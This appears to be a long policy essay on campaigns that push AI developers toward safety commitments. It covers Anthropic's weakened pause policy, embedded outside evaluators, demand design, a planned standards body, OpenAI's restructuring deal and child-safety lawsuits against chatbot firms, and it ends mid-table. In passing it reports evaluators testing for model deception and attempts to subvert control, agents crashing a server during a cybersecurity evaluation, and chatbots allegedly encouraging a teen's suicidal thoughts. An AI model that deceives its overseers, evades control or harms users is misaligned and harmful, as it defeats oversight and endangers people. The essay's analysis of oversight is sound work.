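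Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if other developers had weaker ones. Under the new version, it begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if others do. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. The old rule kept the strong safeguards in place in that case, but the new one requires "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor before Anthropic has to delay anything.

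OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called "moving the goalposts", as Axios reports. Their clauses date from 2025, so they can't be examples of the feared effect, in which other developers use version 3.0, a 2026 policy, as an excuse. Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024 could have influenced them, but it is at least as likely that each company faced the same competition and reached the same conclusion.

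### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 another promise spread in much the same way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and that Altman then pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since announced arrangements, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

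| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Main evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce |
| Known size and length | Six METR staff; Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Six Apollo staff for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | A scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Groups publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

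OpenAI has brought in more organisations, but each has a narrower task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, both during training and in internal use. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what limited its work, which lets readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or wasn't allowed to look.

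NPR and Mowshowitz both think the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman pledged. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord (the Joint Commitment) and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

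Anthropic's arrangement is broader, but it still limits what outsiders can check. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is independent, though *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) disputes this. METR shares a building with some AI company staff and acknowledges strong social ties to them, and Gyges adds that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

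Several causes besides campaigners and Anthropic's example contributed to this spread. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models. The Hugging Face hack then gave evaluators a new argument. Apollo points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model couldn't have caught a problem that arose earlier in development. Apollo benefits from this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

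By 15 September OpenAI was backing a bill in Congress that would require developers to embed outside evaluators, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Two weeks later, both companies signed the Joint Commitment.

Competition probably prompted Altman's pledge, which came within days of Amodei's and offered the same thing. The accord seems to have had more influence on what OpenAI delivered, since it requires an independent evaluator but not employee-level access. If so, Anthropic's example led OpenAI to promise more than the accord required it to do. The four other signatories must hire auditors by the end of December, so their arrangements will be weak evidence of whether developers imitate one another.

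### Pressing the leader or the laggard

Campaigners who want an industry-wide standard can press the most willing developer to set it or the least willing one to meet it. The record supports starting with the leader when a safeguard is new and fairly cheap. Other companies copied the idea of a framework and the promise of outside access soon after Anthropic adopted them. A working example counters the objection that nobody knows how to do it, and it gives lawmakers something to require. But in both cases many of the copies were weaker than the original, and most companies did not act until governments set a deadline.

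Leader-first campaigns work much less well for safeguards that put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had a policy that could require it to pause, but after more than two years, no competitor had done anything that made it confident enough to keep the policy. More pressure might have delayed the reversal, but only by leaving Anthropic at a growing disadvantage to its competitors.

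Pressing laggards has a poorer record so far. The campaign against Cognition won a policy that campaigners hadn't asked for, and Mistral and Zhipu AI missed the Seoul deadline by more than a year. Yet the clauses about competitors make laggards more important. Suppose a developer will keep an expensive safeguard only if all five of its competitors have it. Four each have a 95 percent chance of adopting it, and the fifth, the laggard, has a 50 percent chance. If they decide independently, the chance that all five adopt it is 41 percent. Persuading one of the four to adopt it for certain raises that to 43 percent, while raising the laggard's chance to 90 percent raises it to 73 percent.

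The laggard must be a developer whose models are good enough to trigger the clauses, which rules out small start-ups and may include Chinese developers that Western campaigners can hardly influence. A law or an accord that covers every relevant company would do more than a campaign against any one of them. In its policy, Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is markedly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. A group that wins such a safeguard from OpenAI can therefore ask Anthropic for it next, though Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

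Companies are likely to retreat from a safeguard together when it becomes more burdensome as models improve, each company may relax it if another does, and none can check what the others are doing. British restaurant chains left the Better Chicken Commitment on the same day, through an organisation they had set up together. AI developers weakened their promises to pause one at a time over about two years, with no sign of coordination. Campaigners may find a staggered retreat harder to oppose, because each company can point to a competitor that moved first. Embedded evaluators could make such a retreat less likely if they were allowed to compare safeguards across companies. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but each company controls what METR may reveal about it.

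## Demands that can be checked and demands that constrain

Campaigners could ask Anthropic to redact less of METR's reports about it, or to hold back any model that METR considers too dangerous. Readers could check whether the reports had fewer redactions, though Anthropic might go on releasing the same models. Holding back a dangerous model would matter far more, but outsiders seldom learn which models a company has held back, or why.

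Many safety demands involve a trade-off between how easily outsiders can check them and how much they constrain the company. Anyone can check whether a company published a safety report on release day, but the company may have written the report after deciding to release the model. A promise to withhold dangerous models could prevent a disaster, but the company usually runs the tests and decides what counts as dangerous.

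### Four tests for a demand

Campaigners can compare possible demands by asking four questions:

1. Can an outsider observe whether the company has complied?
2. How much discretion does the demand leave the company?
3. What would it cost the company to comply?
4. How can the company leave the commitment later?

Commitments often leave companies discretion over definitions, such as when a model counts as "deployed", which PauseAI asked Google to settle. Even a numerical threshold leaves room for argument, as when xAI maintained that its honesty threshold didn't apply to a coding model.

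A demand that costs the company nothing is easy to win, but it probably asks for something the company was doing anyway.

Campaigners tend to think last about how a developer could back out of a commitment. A large developer in California has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the change and the reasons, so critics may learn of it too late to object. A campaign could instead ask for advance notice, such as a promise to announce any weakening 90 days before it takes effect.

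### One demand in three versions

Testing by outsiders before release is a common demand, and a company could agree to it in very different words.

- **Vague:** "We intend to explore independent testing of our most capable models, where appropriate."
- **Checkable:** "On the day we release a model, we will name every outside group that tested it, give the dates of its access, and publish its own summary of what it found."
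- **Binding:** "We will not release a model, or use it widely ourselves, until an evaluator we did not choose confirms in public that it is within published limits. If we break this promise, a named third party can take us to arbitration."

The vague wording is close to real policies. METR described three developers' frameworks as expressing "intentions to explore" oversight by third parties or boards.

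| Test | Vague | Checkable | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider observe it? | No, since a single meeting could count as exploring | Yes, on release day | Yes for releases, but internal use is hard to see |
| How much discretion is left? | Almost all of it | The company picks the testers and decides what to do about their findings | The evaluator decides, though the company may dispute which models count |
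| What does it cost? | Nothing | Some staff time and possible embarrassment | A delay to every release, and a longer one when a model fails |
| How can the company leave? | It never needs to | By leaving out the statement, which people would notice | By breaking or openly ending a contract |

Under the checkable version, the list of dates would have shown on release day that the UK AI Security Institute hadn't yet received Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a company could give testers two days, publish their alarming summary, release the model anyway and still keep its promise. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. In Bogen's view, they also need agreed ways to measure risk, a channel for reporting failures to people outside the company, and a rule requiring the company to fix what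 they find.

The binding version contains such a rule, and most of its cost comes from delay. Suppose outside review adds one week to every release, and one model in ten fails and takes eight more weeks to fix. The average delay is then 1.8 weeks. If each month of delay costs the developer $5 billion, as in the earlier example of a close race, the promise costs it about $2 billion per release. No campaign against an AI developer has yet threatened harm on that scale.

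Anthropic would accept something like the binding version if it applied to everyone, so that competitors faced the same delays. In June 2026 it proposed a law that would require frontier developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

A campaign too weak to win the binding version can still ask for more than disclosure. It could demand that testers get at least three weeks with each model, or that the company publish a written answer to every serious warning before release. The company would still make the final decision, but it would have to explain publicly why it overruled its testers.

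### Promising to follow a future standard

All of these versions assume that someone knows what to test for. The chicken pledges that Johnston wanted to adapt for AI avoided that problem. Johnston recalls that food companies promised that by 2024 they would use whatever breeds the certifier G.A.P. approved after research then under way at the University of Guelph. The pledges also protected campaigners if a breeder later lowered its standards. Similarly, an AI developer could promise now to put all future models through whatever tests a trusted body later approved, and to publish the results.

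This device gets a company to commit before it knows what the promise will cost, but the company may break the promise if the cost turns out to be high. Suppose the company thinks the future standard is equally likely to cost it 10 or 90, and the campaign threatens harm of 60. The expected cost is 50, so the company signs. It complies if the standard turns out to cost 10, but if the standard costs 90, it does better to break the promise and suffer harm of at most 60. In the Better Chicken Commitment, the part that British companies most clearly failed to meet was the breed requirement, which turned out to be expensive.

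The certifier may also take years to publish a standard, or never publish one. Campaigners can guard against this by naming a fallback, such as an existing set of tests that the company will use if no standard appears by a certain date. An early pledge may also help create the certifier. Anthropic has argued that broader outside review isn't feasible because no established organisations do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would show them there is demand.

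### Who could certify AI tests

By September 2026 the leading developers were trying to create a certifier themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 15 September it was working on a standards body with the other two companies. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

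The planned body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, according to a Chinese summary of the plan, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Johnston had wanted a similar body three years earlier.

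The companies modelled the new body on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. But FINRA gets its authority from the government. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has said how the new body would enforce its standards. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

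Its independence is also uncertain. According to 李, the working group's possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, though the group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. If Barnes took the role, METR might need approval from a body that its chief executive advised. Johnston's idea was to keep the certifier separate from the evaluators.

A government could certify tests instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests models that developers hand over before release, as JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* describes. Unlike a private certifier, the government can also stop a release. In June 2026 it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security, according to Fortune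 (2026). But Fortune also reports that in August the White House refused to publish the model evaluation framework it had just reviewed with developers. If a company promised to meet a secret standard, outsiders couldn't tell what its models had passed.

The developers' leaders disagree about how much power the certifier should have. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight, with voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory. Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. Rubio-Licht writes that Musk wants developers to test one another's models, including the leading Chinese ones. Competitors have the skill and a strong motive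 to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them.

Gallagher would borrow from accounting. In the United States, an independent board, not the companies themselves, writes the rules that auditors check public companies' books against, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version of this for AI, in which the government would set the goals and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

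### Why lawyers prefer vague promises

A specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. Under US consumer law, a company can be liable for deception if it makes a claim likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. A company's claim that it takes safety seriously is hard to disprove. But if it says that outside experts test every model before release, one untested model makes the statement false, so a cautious lawyer would take out the word "every".

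The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this law, began an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. A spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over potential consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

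The marketing materials would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The agency hasn't said it is doing so, and the reported requests don't single out voluntary safety commitments. The reporting doesn't describe a formal accusation against either company, or any promise that a company has made vaguer in response. The law clearly gives companies an incentive to be vague, but there is no evidence yet of how much the inquiry has strengthened it.

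California's legislature reduced a similar risk when it wrote SB 53. The bill prohibited false or misleading statements, but amendments exempted statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. A developer therefore has less to fear from an honest mistake, but it must still follow its own framework, so each specific rule it adds is another it can break.

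### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic dealt with this by keeping its legal framework separate from its voluntary policy. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports. It wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than submit its Responsible Scaling Policy.

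Anthropic said it would use the new framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practices, even where they exceed or differ from the law. This is reasonable, because a company that risks a penalty for every rule it writes down will write fewer ambitious ones. If Anthropic had been allowed only one document, it might have weakened its voluntary commitments to match the legal requirements.

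Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, sees this thinner document as an attempt to minimise Anthropic's obligations, and argues that an auditor who checked whether the company had followed it would probably find that it had. The auditors that six companies must hire under the Joint Commitment could face the same problem if the minimum standards due in January are weak.

Although the legal document is thinner in other respects, it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which Anthropic left out of its voluntary policy in February 2026, as Williams and Freund point out.

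That February revision also removed the pause commitment. Putting the commitment in the legal document wouldn't have prevented this, since Anthropic could have revised that document too. Whether a rule is in the legal document matters more while the rule is in force, because SB 53's duty to follow a framework covers only that document.

Campaigners could therefore ask a developer to copy a particular safeguard from its voluntary policy into its legal one, and anyone could check whether it had done so. A company that already meant to keep the promise would give up little by agreeing, so a refusal would be some evidence that it didn't, though the company might fairly answer that it needs to revise technical rules quickly. OpenAI would be another obvious target because it too has named a separate document as its framework under the law.

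### Whether disclosure replaces limits or leads to them

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and so do the demands campaigners find easiest to win. Some critics worry that disclosure replaces real limits. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in the same revision that dropped the pause commitment. In experiments on voluntary environmental programmes, modest steps by companies made people less inclined to seek strict rules, which suggests a wider danger.

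The opposing argument is that nobody can write good limits without better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, warns that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check what the companies say. The report calls this a first step and argues that it shouldn't be the last. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but neither company would obviously gain from the stricter rules the report leaves open.

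Developers' disclosures have already provided evidence for stronger demands. The Midas Project based its first complaint under SB 53 on OpenAI's system card, and the lawsuits against developers rely partly on incidents that the companies disclosed.

Disclosure rules also probably did not displace anything stricter in the American states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills gained little support, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Anthropic's pause commitment is a better example of displacement, but the company's stated reasons for dropping it would have applied even without Risk Reports.

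Disclosure helps less when the information doesn't reach the people who could use it. Models can be dangerous before release, when only the developer's staff can use them. California's legislators removed the risk assessments for such models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements, and developers send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. Officials may learn enough from the summaries to propose limits, but campaigners can't cite them. Developers have also seen their disclosures used in lawsuits, which gives them a reason to reveal as little as the law allows.

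## The campaign to attorneys general over OpenAI's restructuring

One safety promise by an AI developer resembles a binding demand because an outsider can enforce it in court. OpenAI made it on 27 October 2025 in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which lets a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent stop the release of a model. OpenAI accepted the agreement because it wanted to change its corporate structure and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, not to block the change.

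### A charity in control

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to attract investors. The charity's board controlled this arm, and any profits above a cap on investors' returns belonged to the charity.

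A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors if they neglect its purpose, so state attorneys general supervise it. The Delaware attorney general has authority over OpenAI because it is incorporated there, and the California attorney general has authority because it operates and holds charitable assets there. Unlike most campaigners, OpenAI's critics could therefore ask officials to block a transaction.

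By delaying the restructuring, the attorneys general could put a great deal of OpenAI's funding at risk without winning a case. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said some investors could reclaim their money with interest if it failed to simplify its capital structure. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) connects the restructuring plan with an investor deadline in a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank.

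### From the plan to the agreement

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The corporation would "run and control" the business, while the charity worked on health care, education and science.

Two overlapping campaigns opposed the plan. The first was a coalition of California foundations, unions and civic groups, later known as EyesOnOpenAI. After a first request in January, more than 50 organisations signed the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the restructuring, value the charity's assets and transfer them to independent nonprofits. The second, Not For Private Gain, brought together law professors, AI researchers, advocacy groups and former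 OpenAI employees who wanted the existing charity to stay in control.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI announces its plan |
| 29 January 2025 | The California coalition asks Bonta to act |
| 9 April | The coalition files its petition |
| 17 April | Not For Private Gain writes to both attorneys general |
| 5 May | OpenAI says the charity will keep control |
| 12 May | Not For Private Gain says that "control" alone is not enough |
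| 15 May | OpenAI's lawyers answer the petition |
| June | Watchdog groups publish the OpenAI Files |
| 27 October | OpenAI and California sign their agreement |
| 28 October | Delaware says it does not object, and OpenAI completes the restructuring |

The OpenAI Files, from The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, gathered documents and reporting on OpenAI's restructuring, leadership and conflicts of interest. They appeared after OpenAI had changed its plan, so they can't have caused the change. They could have informed the later negotiations, and Not For Private Gain cited them when it questioned whether OpenAI's directors were independent.

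### OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than a charity could raise, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to Bonta, says that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's structure. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI couldn't keep up, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

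This is a serious argument, because a charity that controls a failing developer has little influence over AI. Not For Private Gain replied that the charity's control was the main reason to prefer OpenAI over its competitors. It also disputed that simplifying investors' shares required removing that control. Later events partly support the second point, since OpenAI dropped the profit caps and completed the restructuring with the charity still formally in charge. But the charity's new powers are weaker than its old ones, so investors may have refused the original arrangement.

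OpenAI's lawyers also called it "just not true" that the charity would lose all control over the core business. Their statement was correct by the time of the letter, but the April petition described the December plan, which OpenAI had changed only ten days before the letter.

### What campaigners asked for and what they got

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the December plan and the 2019 structure. The table lists the main terms alongside the campaigns' demands.

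| Issue | Demand | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The charity keeps full control, and the mission comes before profit in every decision | The charity appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The mission comes first only on safety and security |
| Ownership | Keep the profit caps (Not For Private Gain); move the full value of the assets to independent charities (California coalition) | OpenAI's own charity holds 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, and may receive more shares later. The caps are gone |
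| Safety powers | A board with the expertise, staff, budget and information to oversee the company | The charity's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it |
| State oversight | Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the mission | They can enforce the agreed terms and the duties of the charity's directors, but not a general duty on the company to put the mission first |
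| AGI | It belongs to the charity | The charity has no special right to it |

The agreement also bars the safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from sitting on the company's board, and it gave the charity a year to appoint a second director who isn't on that board. The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The charity must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a reduction in its own rights. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

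It is hard to say whether the charity gained or lost financially. Its 26 percent stake was worth much more than the $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025, but it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. Outsiders can't compare what it gained with what it gave up, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps or how many extra shares the charity might get. The charity gets those shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this condition gives the charity a reason to prefer speed over caution.

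### Whether it was a win

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) later described the restructuring as "a major loss for the public". The two verdicts are compatible because the first compares the outcome with OpenAI's proposal and the second with what the public had before.

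Other campaigners were more critical. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The events of November 2023 support this view. The charity's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned after nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on the boards of the charity and the business when the restructuring took effect. A director who wants the company to release a model must also, as a director of the charity, disregard profit when making the safety decision.

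The California coalition got the least of what it had asked for, because the assets stayed with OpenAI's own charity. EyesOnOpenAI (2026) nevertheless takes some credit for OpenAI's reversal and asks Bonta to revisit the deal.

### How much the campaigns contributed

OpenAI (2025) said the charity would stay in control "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. This is evidence that the campaigns had influence, but OpenAI had reason to credit civic leaders rather than Elon Musk, who was suing it.

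The dates count against EyesOnOpenAI's claim that it helped push Bonta to investigate. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. According to The Markup (2025), the office had also asked OpenAI for answers by 8 January, three weeks before the coalition's first request. Individual groups may have lobbied Bonta earlier. Delaware's review had also been under way for more than a year, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the attorneys general with prompting the May reversal. Both offices had a legal duty to examine the plan whether or not anyone campaigned.

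Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, argued in his lawsuit that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In February 2025 he also offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity that month, possibly to fend off a takeover. OpenAI may therefore have had its own reasons to keep the charity in control two months before the April letters. In April, Bonta's office refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf.

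Former employees are hard to separate from the campaign, because at least nine signed the April letter and one of them, Page Hedley, helped lead the campaign. Others supported Musk's case in a court brief. Investors mostly pushed for the restructuring, which helps explain why OpenAI gave the charity narrower powers instead of keeping the old structure.

The best evidence that campaigners changed something comes from the months after the reversal. On 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that the new company's directors would by default have to balance the mission against profit, whoever appointed them. It asked for the company's founding certificate to put the mission first and for the charity to have the power to dismiss directors. OpenAI's lawyers confirmed the dismissal power in a letter three days later, so OpenAI had probably already decided on it. But the letter still described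 directors as balancing three interests. By October, the certificate required them to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. This is part of what Not For Private Gain had requested, though the attorneys general's own lawyers could easily have spotted the same problem.

### The safety terms in 2026

During the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said it had also caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody had resisted. This is the clearest sign that the committee does more than approve what executives want. Not For Private Gain's account of the testimony doesn't specify which models the committee delayed, or whether it did so before or after the October agreement. The committee already existed in 2024, so the delays could have come before.

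The hack of Hugging Face that July was a harder test. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of its cybersecurity evaluations, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The committee oversees safety during development as well as at release, so it could have been involved in these decisions. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. It later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

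Because of such incidents, Not For Private Gain lists the company as "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission. Noncompliance would be difficult to prove because the duty concerns directors' motives. A careless decision doesn't breach it unless directors made it for the wrong reasons.

Not For Private Gain checked 20 terms in September 2026 and could confirm OpenAI's compliance with only five. It presumed compliance with eight others, mostly because no public evidence suggested a breach, and listed three as potentially broken. One of those three requires the company to give the charity the staff and resources it needs. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has any dedicated staff.

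OpenAI met one of the easily checked terms about six weeks early when, on 9 September, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director who serves only on the charity's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, dismisses this as the bare minimum and suggests the motive may have been public relations. Even so, Christiano knows the subject, and the agreement gave OpenAI a deadline for adding such a director.

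Later that month OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers and mentions no order from the committee. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will sometimes delay a model, but it provides little evidence about the agreement.

EyesOnOpenAI continued to press Bonta in May 2026, asking for an independent valuation of the charity's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Russell reports that the group later asked Bonta to investigate a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras that it considers self-dealing by OpenAI's leaders.

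### Developers without a controlling charity

No charity controls Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX, so attorneys general can't use charity law to supervise how they develop AI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but Not For Private Gain notes that under Delaware law only significant shareholders can enforce such a company's public purpose. By May 2025, more than a decade after the law passed, no shareholder had done so in any reported case. A campaign to hold Anthropic to its mission would therefore have to win over its investors, who may lose money if it succeeds.

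The method could work against other charities that try to give up control of a business. The California coalition took it from cases in the 1990s, when state regulators made nonprofit health providers fund independent foundations as they became for-profit companies. OpenAI's lawyers objected that those cases relied on a statute specific to health facilities.

Even at OpenAI, the attorneys general had the most leverage while the company was waiting for them to approve its restructuring plan. OpenAI reportedly intends to offer shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If that required the charity to give up some of its rights, the attorneys general would get advance notice, but the agreement doesn't give them a veto. To block this, they would have to persuade the charity's directors or go to court.

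California Attorney General Bonta sued both the charity and the company over the Hugging Face hack, but he used the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to developers that no charity controls. The state sued after the attack, whereas charity law had let it negotiate safety terms before OpenAI could restructure.

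## Campaigns by parents and child-safety groups against chatbot companies

In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, wrote to the company about people who had died after long conversations with chatbots. Parents and child-safety groups had been pressing chatbot companies over such harms for nearly a year. The parents and groups sometimes won changes within days, while PauseAI and The Midas Project waited months and got less.

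### Character.AI

Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters that act as friends, partners or fictional heroes. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders, in Florida on 22 October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app was defective and had caused his death. The same day, Character.AI announced protections for minors, including a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line. Two Texas families sued on 9 December, and three days later the company announced a separate model for teenagers. It must have started work on the model before the second lawsuit, which probably affected only the timing of the announcement.

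In the first important ruling, in May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records (Moen, 2026). The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. This meant Character.AI might have to hand over internal documents and defend itself before a jury.

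Advocacy groups meanwhile asked for more than safeguards. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, said in April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots. In September, Heat Initiative and the parents' group ParentsTogether Action published a test in which adults posing as children chatted with Character.AI's characters for 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes.

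That month the Federal Trade Commission also ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and limit children's use. The commission uses such orders to collect information, and they don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. On 16 September Garcia and two other parents testified to a Senate subcommittee.

On 28 October, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The next day, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month, a change it had probably been preparing for some time. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Those reasons are consistent with several of these pressures and don't show which mattered most.

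### OpenAI and Meta

Another parent at the hearing was Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April. He and his wife, Maria, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The family's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the trial would examine whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

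OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its argument that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. But on the day his family sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A week later, it promised parental controls within a month.

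On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that leaked internal guidelines allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned roughly a dozen AI companies that they would be held accountable for knowingly harming children.

| Company | What critics wanted | What it adopted | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
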